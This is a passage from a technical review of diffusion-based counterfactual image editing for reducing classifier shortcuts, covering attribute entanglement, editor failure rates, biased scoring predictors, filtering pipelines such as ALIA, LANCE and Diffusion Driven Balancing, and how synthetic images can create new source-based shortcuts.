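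The method was tested on small celebrity portraits (64 by 64 pixels), mammograms and chest X-rays, with 1,000 to 1,500 test images from each collection. The table gives the AUC, in percent, of a predictor that infers each attribute's intended value from the edited images. A higher AUC is better for the target attribute, while the AUC for each other attribute should stay close to its value without guidance.

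| Edit | Attribute measured | No guidance (weight 1) | One weight of 3 | Weights of 3 (affected) and 1.2 (invariant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | Smile (target) | 86.5 | 98.8 | 99.6 |
| | Sex | 96.9 | 99.9 | 95.4 |
| | Age | 78.6 | 90.3 | 77.6 |
| Age | Age (target) | 62.3 | 77.7 | 87.6 |
| | Sex | 95.7 | 99.9 | 90.0 |
| | Smile | 87.5 | 98.5 | 86.7 |
| Breast density | Density (target) | 63.4 | 97.8 | 98.6 |
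| | Skin marker | 92.9 | 98.2 | 91.6 |
| Fluid around the lungs | Fluid (target) | 80.8 | 98.6 | 99.6 |
| | Sex | 94.6 | 99.9 | 95.2 |
| | Race | 78.3 | 93.8 | 79.3 |

With one weight, every untouched attribute became easier to predict, in some cases easier than in real images. The age predictor's AUC was 82.8% on real photographs but 90.3% on faces whose smile had been edited. The race predictor's AUC rose from 86.4% on real X-rays to 93.8% on edited ones. The test sets were not identical, but the pattern fits a generator that exaggerates the attributes listed in its condition. In one example, a request for a smile also made the person look older and added glasses, which were not among the listed attributes.

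This amplification matters for removing spurious features because the class should stay the same. An amplified gull keeps its correct label, but a classifier trained on such images might learn an exaggerated version of how gulls look. If the condition lists a second spurious feature, guidance can strengthen that as well. In one mammogram, an edit to breast density increased the number of visible circular skin markers. Xia and colleagues did not train classifiers on the edited images, so how much harm amplification does is unknown.

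Separate weights removed most of the amplification and improved the target scores, but they overcorrected in the age edits. The AUC for sex fell from 95.7% to 90.0%, so some faces lost part of what marked them as male or female. The method assumes that the two groups are independent given the noisy image. But young faces in these photographs are less often male (a correlation of −0.33), so pushing a face toward "old" probably also pushes it toward "male". With a single weight, an equally strong push toward "female" would counteract this in a woman's portrait.

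Other settings support this explanation. With a weight of 2.5 on age, the AUC for sex fell by 9.8 points when the invariant weight was 1.0 and by 3.8 points when it was 1.2. With an invariant weight of 1.5, the AUC for sex rose by 0.7 points, but the age edit became weaker, with an AUC for age of 78.5% instead of 85.1%. Xia and colleagues advise putting strongly entangled attributes in the same group, but the user then can't control them separately. The user must also know the grouping in advance and choose the weights by trial and error.

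In the same experiments, measuring reversibility gave little information about side effects. With a single weight of 3, editing a smile and then undoing it left an average pixel error of 0.263. The method from *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, which takes extra steps to preserve identity, reduced this error to 0.221, but the AUC for sex rose by 3.0 points in both cases. The composition test didn't help detect side effects either. Xia and colleagues left it out because an empty edit has no affected group.

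### Beards, age and other entangled edits

Guidance exaggerates attributes named in the condition. An edit can also add an unnamed attribute because it often appeared with the target in the training photographs. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares methods that explain a classifier by editing a face until the classifier's prediction changes. When an earlier method called ACE made young women look old, some of them got dark patches on the chin. Qiao and colleagues attribute the patches to beards, which are correlated with age among the men in the data.

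They also counted how many attributes each method changed by accident. The figures below show the average count per image for large celebrity portraits and the share of edits that changed the classifier's answer.

| Method | Accidental changes, smile edits | Accidental changes, age edits | Answer changed, smile edits | Answer changed, age edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 2.52 | 4.00 | 90.0% | 94.6% |
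| ACE | 2.76 | 5.73 | 77.5% | 63.5% |
| Qiao and colleagues | 2.42 | 5.33 | 97.9% | 96.2% |

Age edits changed at least four other attributes on average with every method, including the one designed to prevent this. That method splits the classifier's internal features into those that determine the label and those that only correlate with it, and penalizes changes to the second group. As the penalty grew, fewer edits changed the classifier's answer. Qiao and colleagues conclude that many of the edits had changed the answer by changing spurious features. That may be right, but almost any tighter limit on an edit would make the answer harder to change.

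*Causal-Adapter* uses a causal graph for faces in which gender affects whether a person has a beard, but not the reverse. Adding a beard to a woman should therefore produce a bearded woman. The simplest version of the system also gave her male facial features, and it changed people's skin color or age when making them bald. The full version links each attribute to its own token in the text prompt and trains the tokens to stay distinct. It produced the bearded woman, and its baldness edits made only minor changes to the face.

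The paper also scores *minimality*, meaning how little an edit affects everything else. Lower scores are better, and an older autoencoder scored slightly better than the full system (0.299 compared with 0.310). But the autoencoder was much worse at adding or removing beards, with an F1 of 29.6% compared with 52.1%. An editor that barely changes an image has few side effects, so a minimality score is hard to interpret without an effectiveness score.

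Developers of general image editors face the same entanglement. To train *VIBE*, an editor that follows written instructions, Alekseenko, Gordeev and colleagues (2026) made some of the image pairs with "concept sliders". These are small add-ons to a diffusion model, each meant to adjust one attribute, such as muscularity or surprise. Because sliders can alter other attributes too, the team estimated age and gender before and after each edit. They required the estimated gender to stay the same and, for sliders unrelated to age, the estimated age to change by at most three years.

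### Failure rates of general-purpose editors

Most people who want to replace a background will use a general image editor that follows text instructions. The best evidence on how often these editors fail comes from projects that had to discard bad edits when building a dataset.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DEAL-300K*, built a collection for training programs to locate edited regions. A language model that can read images wrote two instructions for each of 123,287 photographs, and an editor called InstructPix2Pix carried them out without a mask. Simply subtracting the original from the edited image did not show what had changed, because a diffusion editor slightly alters every pixel. They trained a separate network to mark meaningful changes, and sorted the failures by the area it marked:

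- At least 99% of the image changed, so the editor had made an almost entirely new picture.
- Less than 99% changed, but the changes included regions that the instruction did not concern.
- Less than 1% changed, so the editor had essentially returned the original.

The final dataset contains 221,097 of the 246,574 edited images, so about 10% were dropped. Of the 4,000 edits that a person checked, 401 were clearly poor, also about 10%. The true failure rate must be higher, because Zhang and colleagues kept edits to unintended regions for training. Such edits are useful for learning to locate changes but would be harmful in a set of counterfactual bird images. Zhang and colleagues also did not test whether an edit of the right size in the right place showed what the instruction asked for.

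Area would be a weaker check for background replacement. If a gull fills 15% of a photograph, a perfect edit changes about 85% of it. An edit that also redraws the gull changes 100%, so the 99% rule would reject it. But if the gull fills only 0.5% of the photograph, a perfect edit changes 99.5%, and the rule would reject that too.

Alekseenko and colleagues rejected a larger share. One automatic scorer removed about 15% of the data for the main fine-tuning stage. They then noticed that faces had often moved slightly in edited images with checkerboard patterns or compression-like noise. Because they could not detect the noise reliably, they used the movement as a sign of it. They discarded every pair in which the largest face before and after the edit overlapped by less than 90% of the combined area, which removed about 35% of the data. A pair fails this test if the face moves sideways by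 little more than 5% of its width, so the 35% includes many edits that a person would accept. It measures how often faces moved rather than how often edits failed to follow instructions.

Le, Lal and Howard (2023), in *COCO-Counterfactuals*, changed one noun in a caption, such as "remote" to "toy", and generated an image for each version. To keep the rest of the scene the same, they had both images share part of the generator's attention (the mechanism that links words to image regions). They generated 100 image pairs for each of 24,508 caption pairs and filtered them with CLIP. For 29% of the caption pairs, none of the 100 image pairs passed.

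Annotators then saw each surviving image and chose which of the two captions fitted it better.

| Image made from | Correct caption | Other caption | Neither | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original caption | 79.1% | 8.2% | 10.2% | 2.6% |
| Changed caption | 67.3% | 18.4% | 10.7% | 3.6% |

Annotators thought the old noun fitted better in 18.4% of the images made from a changed caption, a sign that the edit failed. Le and colleagues suspect that this happens because shared attention ties the second image to the first. If so, the technique that preserves the scene also preserves what was supposed to change. Not all the errors come from editing, since images made from the original caption matched it only 79.1% of the time. The annotators did not judge whether the rest of the scene had stayed the same.

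Newer editors are much better than those used to make these datasets. On ImgEdit, a benchmark in which the language model GPT-4.1 rates edits from 1 to 5, the original InstructPix2Pix scored 1.44 for background edits and *VIBE* scored 4.22. Alekseenko and colleagues also used GEdit-Bench, which scores semantic consistency and visual quality separately. *VIBE* got 7.91 out of 10 for the first and 6.33 for the second. The two figures that matter most for counterfactual training are how often the old background remained and how often the subject changed. Neither result includes them, and a background score of 4.22 could reflect either fault.

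### When the scoring predictor is biased

Effectiveness scores rely on a predictor, and a biased predictor is likely to do worst on edited images, because a successful background edit puts the bird in a minority group. Sagawa and colleagues' bird classifier was right only 60% of the time on its worst group. If that group is waterbirds on land, and someone used the classifier to check gulls that a perfect editor had moved to land, it would wrongly count 40% of them as ruined by the edit.

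The opposite error, giving a completely failed edit a perfect score, is also possible. If every landbird in the dataset appears on land and every waterbird on water, a predictor meant to recognize backgrounds can learn to recognize the bird instead. When the crossed generator is asked for a land background but produces a warbler on a lake, this predictor still outputs "land" because of the warbler.

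Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, tested how much face predictors share features. They edited a face image until one predictor's output fell by about 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, and then ran other predictors on the edited image. Their measure, *relative change*, divides the change in another predictor's output by the change in the first one's. A value of 1 means both outputs changed by the same amount, and 0 means the other predictor's output did not change.

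To check the measure, they built a biased smile predictor by adding 0.3 times the output of an eyebrow predictor to the output of an ordinary smile predictor. In their example, the relative change for arched eyebrows rose from 0.01 to 0.97. They then compared pairs of ordinary predictors, using 400 images per attribute. The predictors for "pointy nose" and "smiling" changed together strongly, although the two attributes were only weakly correlated in the training labels. The labels for "male" and "big nose" were strongly correlated, but their predictors hardly changed together. Correlations in the training data are therefore a poor guide to which shortcuts a predictor has learned.

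This method cannot always distinguish a biased predictor from an entangled edit. If an edit to the nose also makes the face smile, the smile predictor's response is correct. The predictors that Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari used differed only in their last layer, so they probably shared features, but someone still has to look at the image to find out which occurred. The same ambiguity affects the accidental changes that Qiao and colleagues counted.

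A predictor can also respond to a change that no person would see, as with adversarial examples. Qiao and colleagues pass their own edits through a diffusion model to remove such noise. The risk is greatest when the editor was trained against a predictor, because it can then learn to produce the desired prediction without making a convincing edit. *Causal-Adapter* describes a possible case, in which a hierarchical autoencoder fine-tuned with a classifier beat the paper's own system on age edits (an F1 of 65.4% compared with 58.5%) but produced images with what the paper calls "classifier-biased artifacts". This is a judgment about a competing method, though the autoencoder's images also scored much worse on a standard measure of realism.

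One way to score edits is to use predictors trained on data without the spurious correlation, as Ibrahim and colleagues did with digits. They could generate as many unbiased digits as they needed, but a balanced set of real photographs large enough to train a good predictor might be better used to train the classifier itself. For simple factors, such as the thickness of a digit, Monteiro and colleagues allow a hand-coded program to replace the predictor. Neither the predictor nor its training signal should have been used in making the edits.

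If a predictor's error rate is known, one can correct for it. Suppose a background predictor is right 90% of the time on both land and water, and a share q of the edits succeed. The measured success rate will be 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q), or 0.1 + 0.8q. A measured rate of 74% means that 80% of the edits succeeded, and a perfect editor would score only 90%. The correction assumes that the predictor is as accurate on edited images as on real ones, so someone should check a sample of the edited images by hand.

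Large vision-language models now do much of the checking of edited images, but their agreement with people is moderate. Alekseenko and colleagues compared several of these models' assessments with human ratings of 2,994 edits.

| Scoring model | Correlation with human ratings of instruction following | Correlation with human ratings of visual quality |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B | 0.44 | 0.20 |
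| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, fine-tuned on human ratings | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned on human ratings | 0.64 | 0.57 |

Fine-tuning on about 12,000 rated examples made the small Qwen model slightly better than the newer Gemini 3 Flash. With a correlation of 0.64, the model and the person still disagree on many individual edits. Such scores are better for comparing editors over thousands of images than for deciding whether a single edit preserved the gull.

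Human raters are more consistent when the question is narrow. In the caption study, three people labeled each image in a 10% sample, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.74, where 1 is perfect. But people can't see a forest encoded in faint changes of brightness. To detect it, one can train a new classifier to recover the old background from the edited images, as Islam and colleagues did with hospitals, and test it on edited images it has not seen.

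## Training experiments: edited photographs and the filters that screen them

Most of the scores described above can also serve as filters. A large edited training set has too many images to inspect by hand, so a program scores each one, discards the worst and passes the rest to the classifier. Training one classifier with the filter and another without it shows how much the bad images reduce accuracy. In the clearest such comparison, the unfiltered edits raised worst-group accuracy by 14 to 40 points, and filtering added another 0.6 to 4.1 points, depending on the dataset.

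### Choosing, making and screening an edit

*Diversify Your Vision Datasets with Automatic Diffusion-Based Augmentation* (Dunlap, Umino and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALIA, an early pipeline that automated the whole process in three steps.

1. A captioning model describes the training images. The language model GPT-4 then condenses 200 of the captions into fewer than ten settings that don't mention the class, such as a bird at the water's edge.
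2. Stable Diffusion edits each photograph to match a setting. One version works like SDEdit, and the other uses InstructPix2Pix.
3. Two filters discard bad results.

Dunlap and colleagues distinguish three kinds of bad result: an image that has little to do with the original, one that has barely changed, and one that has lost what defines its class. The first filter uses CLIP to choose the best description of each edited image from a short list, such as "a photo of a bird", "a photo of a scene" and "a photo of geometric shapes". It discards any image that CLIP doesn't match to the bird description. The filter removes the unrelated images but often misses the other two kinds.

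The second filter uses a classifier trained on the original photographs. For each class y, a threshold t_y is the average probability that the classifier gives the correct label on the training images of that class. If the classifier predicts class ŷ for an edited image x′, the filter discards the image when

p(ŷ | x′) ≥ t_ŷ

A confident prediction probably means that the edit either changed too little to be useful (if the prediction is correct) or turned the object into something else (if it is wrong).

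On camera-trap photographs of animals, adding ALIA's images improved accuracy by 17% over the original data alone, more than adding real photographs did. But the settings in those images came from empty photographs of the test locations, which gave ALIA information about the test. Strong edits gave an accuracy of 84.9% and weak ones 76.1%, even though strong edits damage the animal more often. Dunlap and colleagues credit the filters with limiting that damage. On a bird species dataset, they revised their original results after fixing a bug in their code, and reported that conventional augmentation, which distorts or recombines the photographs, beat ALIA.

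ALIA was tested on a harder version of Waterbirds than usual, with all the minority images removed, leaving 874 landbirds on land and 265 waterbirds on water. *A Survey on Data Augmentation in Large Model Era* (2024) reports that ALIA still improved class-balanced accuracy by 7% compared with other augmentation methods. Adding real minority images gave higher overall accuracy, however. Stable Diffusion presumably supplied the missing combinations from what it had learned from web images. In every published example from the noise-based editor, though, the bird was badly damaged or missing.

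ALIA chooses its prompts before it generates any images. *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models* (2024) calls it an "open-loop" method because neither the classifier's errors nor the generated images can change the prompts. If the editor keeps failing on one setting, ALIA can only discard the results.

### LANCE: edited captions as a test

*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) uses edited images to test classifiers rather than train them. A captioning model describes a test photograph, and a language model changes one thing in the caption: the subject, another object, the background, an adjective or the style. A diffusion model then edits the photograph to match the new caption.

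The first filter acts on the caption. It discards a change if the new words are close in meaning to the class label, or to the words they replace. The second acts on the image and uses CLIP's numerical codes for pictures (E_I) and text (E_T). It compares the direction in which the image moved with the direction in which the caption moved:

similarity = cos( E_I(x′) − E_I(x), E_T(c′) − E_T(c) )

Here x and c are the original image and caption, and x′ and c′ are the edited ones. A final check requires the edited image to match the edited caption better than the original caption.

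Prabhu and colleagues checked the caption filter by hand on 500 examples. It caught 98.4% of the changes that a person would have removed, and 97.2% of its removals were correct. In one error, the filter failed to remove an edit that turned a typewriter into a painting in a photograph labeled "space bar".

Fifteen people rated a sample of 50 images. They found the original label still plausible for 95% of the images and for 93% of those with new backgrounds. Background edits scored lowest for following the edit request (3.3 out of 5), because the editor sometimes changed the wrong region. Some edits that passed the filters reproduced correlations from the generator's training data. For example, changing "woman" to "lifeguard" also changed the person's apparent gender.

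The classifiers did worse on the edited images. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 79.9% to 74.0%, but stayed at 79.9% when the photographs were reconstructed without an edit. However, if 5% of the edited images no longer fit their labels, those images could account for up to 5 points of the 5.9-point drop. The sample of 50 is too small to determine how much of the drop they did account for.

Both pipelines used versions of Stable Diffusion that much better editors have since replaced, so their failure rates are now mainly of historical interest. Their filters remain relevant because later methods still use CLIP or the biased classifier itself to evaluate edits.

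### Repainting the object and keeping the background

ALIA tries to keep the bird and change its surroundings. Diffusion Driven Balancing (*DDB*; Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar, 2025) instead keeps the lake, repaints the gull as a landbird and changes the label to match.

The method first adds a new word to Stable Diffusion for each class by *textual inversion*, which adjusts the word's numerical code until prompts containing it reproduce a few dozen sample images of that class. The researchers prefer minority images for this step, so that the word for "landbird" doesn't also come to mean "forest". The method then selects the training images on which an ordinarily trained classifier has the lowest error, since nearly all of these should belong to the majority groups.

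A segmentation program outlines the bird to make an edit mask M, which is 1 inside the outline and 0 outside it. The diffusion model adds noise only inside the mask:

zₜ = (1 − M) ⊙ z₀ + M ⊙ (√ᾱₜ z₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε)

Here z₀ is the encoded photograph, ε is random noise, ᾱₜ sets how much of the original remains at step t, and ⊙ is element-by-element multiplication. The model then removes the noise, guided by a prompt containing the new word, and leaves the area outside the mask unchanged.

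A failed edit does more harm when it was meant to repaint the object than when it was meant to change the background. If an attempt to repaint a gull as a landbird fails, the training set gains a gull on a lake labeled "landbird", whereas a failed background edit only adds another correctly labeled gull on a lake. Screening should therefore matter more for this method than for ALIA.

The filter applies two rules, both based on the biased classifier. First, the probability of the old class must fall below its average on real training images of that class. This is meant to catch images that still show the old bird. Second, the repainted region must contribute enough to the score for the new class. *Integrated gradients* measure that contribution by following a straight line from the original image x to the edited image x′ and adding up the effect of each pixel k on the new class's score f:

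IG_k = (x′_k − x_k) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x + α(x′ − x)) / ∂x_k dα

The filter sums IG_k inside the mask and discards the image if the total is below a threshold. This removes images in which the old bird is gone but nothing recognizable has replaced it.

Yazdan Parast and colleagues tested the method on Waterbirds, on hair color in CelebA, and on MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs in which dogs tend to appear with benches and bikes, and cats with beds and sofas. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent.

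| Dataset | Ordinary training | Edits without filter | Edits with filter | Edits discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.6 | 91.3 | 93.0 | 38% |
| CelebA (hair color) | 42.2 | 81.7 | 85.8 | 59% |
| MetaShift | 67.0 | 80.6 | 81.2 | 54% |

The filter accounts for less than a tenth of the improvement on every dataset, although it discarded more than half of the edits on two of them. Either training works despite many bad edits, as the earlier arithmetic suggests it can, or many of the discarded images were good. The paper doesn't show how many of the discarded images were bad, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

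Some of the edits clearly needed to be discarded. In MetaShift, the filter removed about 75% of the attempts to turn dogs into cats, because many of the photographs showed a tiny dog or none at all. In CelebA, the segmentation program often failed to find hair on people who were bald or wore hats.

The learned word seems to add about as much as the filter, but the estimate is rough. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 88.9% without the learned word and 90.5%, 89.9%, 93.0% and 90.3% when the method learned it from 10, 20, 30 and 40 images. Part of the 93.0% may be luck, since there is no obvious reason for accuracy to peak at 30 images. Those four results vary by up to 3.1 points, more than the 1.7 points that the filter added on Waterbirds. The main result's small error margin (0.1 points) covers only variation from retraining the classifier, not from regenerating the images.

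Edits can be wasted in another way on CelebA, where non-blond men and women are about equally common, so low error did not identify a majority group. Of the 12,000 non-blond faces selected for editing, 5,125 were women, the minority group. Turning them blond would add more blond women, who were already common.

The gains also came with a drop in average accuracy on CelebA, from 96.0% to 87.3%. A simpler method, DFR, retrains only the classifier's last layer on a balanced set of real photographs, and it reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA. DFR needs group labels for those photographs, while Diffusion Driven Balancing uses group labels mainly to choose its settings. If the labels DFR needs are available, Diffusion Driven Balancing offers a clear advantage only on MetaShift, where DFR reached 72.8%.

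### Asking a judge whether the class changed

*Counterfactual knowledge distillation* makes use of edits that change a classifier's answer without changing the true class. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) starts with a biased classifier, called the student, and edits each image until the student's answer changes. A judge, called the teacher, then compares the original and edited images and decides whether the class really changed.

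Suppose the student has learned to use gender as a shortcut for blond hair. To change its prediction for a blond woman to "not blond", the editor might turn her into a blond man. The teacher still classifies the hair as blond, so the image enters the training set with the label "blond". This gives the student an example from a rare group without anyone having to identify gender as the problem in advance. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) also uses the term *false counterfactual* for this kind of edit and *true counterfactual* for one that darkens the hair. The 2025 description of the method also includes adding true counterfactuals under the new label, but its pseudocode and the later papers discard them.

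Bender and colleagues tested the method on five datasets. In *Square*, the class is the brightness of a small square, and the spurious feature is the brightness of the background. In a set of faces, the class is whether the person smiles, and the spurious feature is how visible a copyright tag is. In Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images, the class is whether there is a tumor, and the spurious feature is the hospital. Each training set had 1,000 images with a correlation of 0.96. The table shows the method's *average group accuracy*, the plain average of the accuracies on the four groups, with four different editors.

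| Dataset | Before correction | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 51.1 | 51.1 | 51.1 | 88.1 | 94.5 |
| Smiles | 51.4 | 79.4 | 62.1 | 60.6 | 79.6 |
| Tumors | 55.3 | 55.3 | 48.4 | 50.8 | 78.7 |

With weak editors, the correction often had no effect, and two of them lowered accuracy on tumors. Bender and colleagues say that these editors may fail to reach the target, favor features that occupy few pixels, or repeat the same change. A preference for small features explains how ACE could do well on the copyright tag and fail on the *Square* background, which fills most of the picture. Because a judge only rejects bad edits, it can't supply the edit that the student needed.

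The quality of the teacher also matters. On a version of *Square* with a correlation of 0.6, a human teacher, a classifier trained on unbiased data and a program that knew the location of the square all improved the student. A teacher that made random decisions reduced the student's accuracy to chance. It let in images that kept their old label even though their true class had changed.

Most of the experiments used the classifier trained on unbiased data as the teacher. The method worked even when the correlation in the training photographs was perfect. In theory, such photographs can't be used to tell the class from the spurious feature, but the teacher had learned the difference from other data. Bender and colleagues note that the competing methods had perfect group labels, which their own method did not, but a teacher trained on unbiased data is also a substantial advantage.

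### Edits along separate directions

SCE, the editor that worked best in these tests, makes about one image every 50 seconds. Two papers from 2026 describe a faster replacement, the disentangled diffusion autoencoder. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) presented the first version in January, and *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* extended it in October. They are successive reports on one method, so they don't count as independent confirmation.

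The method uses a fixed image model such as CLIP to turn a photograph into a code z. It has a list of directions in the space of codes, each ideally corresponding to one property, such as hair color. An edit moves the code a distance δ along one direction v:

z′ = z + δv

A diffusion model turns z′ back into an image. In January, the editor calculated δ by reflecting either the code or the classifier's score to the opposite side. In October, it moved the code to the most extreme value seen in real validation images. When the researchers used fixed multiples of the distance instead, small steps barely changed the face and large ones made the image stop looking like a photograph.

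Both papers measure *gain*, the share of the remaining error in average group accuracy that the correction removes. The table shows the gain in percent for an ordinary network trained from scratch when 98% of the training images followed the spurious correlation. Some October figures are averages over four runs and others come from a single run.

| Editor | Square, January | Square, October | Hair color, January | Hair color, October |
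|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 0.0 | 69.1 | 18.3 | 16.0 |
| ACE | 0.0 | 38.8 | 19.9 | 7.1 |
| FastDiME | 8.8 | 66.3 | −5.6 | 13.1 |
| SCE | 88.8 | 90.6 | 23.4 | 23.4 |
| Disentangled autoencoder | 82.6 | 77.0 | 20.4 | 35.5 |

In January, SCE was ahead on both datasets. Bender and Morik suspected that their method lost image detail when it recovered the noise behind each photograph. The October version recovered the noise more exactly and used the new step size, and it overtook SCE on hair color. Because both changed, it is unclear which one helped.

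The weaker editors' results differ so much between the two papers that a single run provides little evidence of how well they work. In the October paper, ACE's gain on *Square* had a standard deviation of 38.8 over four runs, as large as the average gain.

The October paper also tested an editor that has only one direction for each classifier, so its edits changed hair color, gender and makeup together. On hair color, its gain averaged 5.0% over four runs with a standard deviation of 13.8, so at least one run must have made the classifier worse. Such entangled edits are a poor fit for this kind of training because, if hair and gender both change, the teacher should classify the result as a true counterfactual and discard it, and the student gets no examples in which only gender changes.

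Since each direction is supposed to have one meaning, a person can save time by looking at a page of examples and approving or rejecting the whole direction at once. Entangled edits also make this shortcut less effective, because a single decision then accepts or rejects good and bad edits together. On *Square*, judging whole directions worked as well as judging every image (a gain of 80.1% compared with 79.2%). On hair color, where the directions were less cleanly separated, the gain fell from 32.7% when judging every image to 20.9% when judging whole directions.

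The October method can check that an edit changed both the real classifier's answer and the intended property in the finished image before counting it as evidence of a shortcut. In a test on a classifier that distinguishes fireboats from lifeboats, one direction appeared to change the answer for 309 images, but only 4 passed this check. Another direction adds or removes a jet of water, which the researchers had planted as the shortcut, and it passed for 92 of 444 images.

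On ordinary ImageNet photographs of railway cars, edits meant to change the tracks often rearranged the whole scene. Training on the edited photographs still raised average group accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%. But the group of freight cars with visible tracks has only 28 test images, so classifying one more of them correctly would raise the average by 0.9 points, more than the entire gain. The rise from 95.5% to 98.1% with the planted water jet is better evidence.

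### Where the filters can go wrong

A filter can accept a bad edit or reject a good one. Suppose that 20 of every 100 edits are bad and a filter removes 14 of them. If it also removes 24 of the 80 good edits, 6 bad and 56 good edits remain, and the share of bad edits falls from 20% to about 10%. If it removes 64 of the good edits, 6 bad and 16 good edits remain, and the share rises to about 27%. A filter therefore raises the share of bad edits in the training set when it rejects good edits at a higher rate than bad ones.

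*Text-image similarity* is most likely to accept bad edits. ALIA's first filter checks only whether the picture shows a bird, so it accepts an edit that turns a gull into a warbler. Dunlap and colleagues observed such misses. LANCE's comparison of directions is stricter, but a large correct change to the background can still hide a smaller unwanted change to the bird. Suppose the new background moves the image's CLIP code exactly as the caption requires, and the change to the bird moves it half as far at a right angle. The similarity is then 1/√1.25, or 0.89, compared with 1 for a perfect edit.

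CLIP might also be unreliable at checking the class itself. In *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025), CLIP without further training had a worst-group accuracy of only 41.6% on Waterbirds. This was measured on unedited images, but it suggests that CLIP, used as a filter, could accept a warbler over land as the requested gull and reject a real gull there. The background may not explain every such error, since *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) traces many of CLIP's mistakes on another benchmark to viewpoint, scale and confusion between similar classes. CLIP's bias may be partly correctable. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) reports significantly better worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds after removing the parts of CLIP that respond to backgrounds.

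Filtering by classifier confidence can reject the images that the training set needs most. The table shows what ALIA's second filter would do with an image of a gull that an editor was supposed to move from a lake to land, assuming that each classifier is confident whenever the cues it uses agree.

| Edited image | Classifier uses only the background | Classifier uses both | Classifier uses only the bird |
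|---|---|---|---|
| Gull still on a lake (failed edit) | Discard | Discard | Discard |
| Gull on land (correct edit) | Discard | Keep | Discard |
| Warbler on land (class changed) | Discard | Discard | Discard |

The filter works as intended only in the middle column, where the classifier is uncertain because it relies on both the bird and the background, which suggest different labels. If the classifier relies entirely on the background, it confidently labels the correct image "landbird", and the filter discards the image as corrupted. The filter also discards the image if the classifier relies entirely on the bird, because a confident, correct label makes the filter treat the image as unchanged.

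The filter in Diffusion Driven Balancing has only the first of these problems. When the method correctly repaints a gull on a lake as a warbler, a classifier that uses the bird lowers its score for "waterbird", and the image passes. A classifier that uses only the lake still predicts "waterbird" with the same score, so the image fails the first and second rules. The filter is therefore likely to be least useful for the most biased classifiers.

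These conclusions follow from the rules, but the worst case did not occur in the experiments. ALIA helped on a version of Waterbirds with no exceptions, and Diffusion Driven Balancing kept 62% of its Waterbirds edits and did better with its filter than without it. Real classifiers usually respond to both cues to some extent. A direct test would be to have people label a sample of the discarded images and count the correct edits in each group. If labels for the spurious feature are available, a classifier trained by group DRO may make a better filter.

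*A biased teacher* causes a different kind of error in counterfactual knowledge distillation. Suppose the teacher also uses gender to recognize blond hair. When the editor turns a blond woman into a blond man, the teacher labels him as not blond and discards a valuable image. When the editor darkens only a woman's hair, the teacher may still label her "blond", and the mislabeled image enters the training set. Results with a random teacher show that bad decisions can ruin a classifier, but Bender and colleagues did not test a teacher with a systematic bias.

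An automatic teacher discards an edited image whenever its answer agrees with the student's. If the two have exactly the same bias, they always agree, so no images enter the training set and the student doesn't change. Bender and colleagues choose the final model by *feedback accuracy*, the share of edits that the teacher accepts as real changes of class. In this case, feedback accuracy would be 100% even though the method had not corrected the classifier.

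## Training experiments: generator artifacts as a new shortcut

If some combinations of class and background consist mostly of generated images, even a faint artifact helps predict the label. A filter that checks images one at a time can't detect this correlation, because it exists only across the training set as a whole.

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 real photographs of waterbirds and 1,000 of landbirds. In each class, 950 photographs show the usual background (water for waterbirds, land for landbirds) and 50 show the other one. An engineer balances the groups by generating 900 images of waterbirds on land and 900 of landbirds on water, and every generated image looks right.

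| Background | Real waterbirds | Synthetic waterbirds | Real landbirds | Synthetic landbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 950 | 0 | 50 | 900 |
| Land | 50 | 900 | 950 | 0 |

Each class now has 950 images on each background, so the background alone no longer predicts the label. But a classifier that can tell real images from synthetic ones could still use the background by reversing its answer on synthetic images. On water, it would predict "waterbird" for a real image and "landbird" for a synthetic one, and on land it would do the opposite. This rule is right on 3,700 of the 3,800 training images without using any features of the bird. It is wrong on all 100 real minority images, so its worst-group accuracy on real photographs is zero.

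Balancing has made the shortcut more accurate. In the original photographs, the background predicted the label 95% of the time and carried 0.71 bits of information about it. In the balanced set, background and source together predict the label 97.4% of the time and carry 0.85 bits. A classifier that uses the bird would get all 3,800 images right, but so would a network that uses the shortcut and memorizes the 100 exceptions, as Sagawa and colleagues' network apparently did on Waterbirds.

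### Why adding images cannot remove the link

Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023), in *From Fake to Real*, prove that no choice of synthetic images can remove this kind of shortcut while all the real images stay in the training set. They write Y for the class, B for the spurious feature and G for the source, real or synthetic. Suppose that in the real data one class occurs more often with b than with b′, and another class occurs more often with b′ than with b. Then every dataset made by adding synthetic images has

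P(Y | B, G) ≠ P(Y)

The real images alone are enough to prove that background and source together give information about the class. Let M be the number of real waterbirds on water and N the number on land, and let M′ and N′ be the same counts for landbirds. If background and source gave no information about the class, the ratio of waterbirds to landbirds would be the same in real water images as in real land images, so M × N′ would equal N × M′. But M is larger than N, and N′ is larger than M′, so M × N′ is larger. In the example, it is 950 × 950, compared with 50 × 50. Adding synthetic images changes none of these four counts. The same argument works for any real dataset in which class and background are statistically dependent, however weakly.

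The theorem is about counts, so it does not show whether a network can detect an image's source or would use that information. If generated images were indistinguishable from photographs, no classifier could follow the rule.

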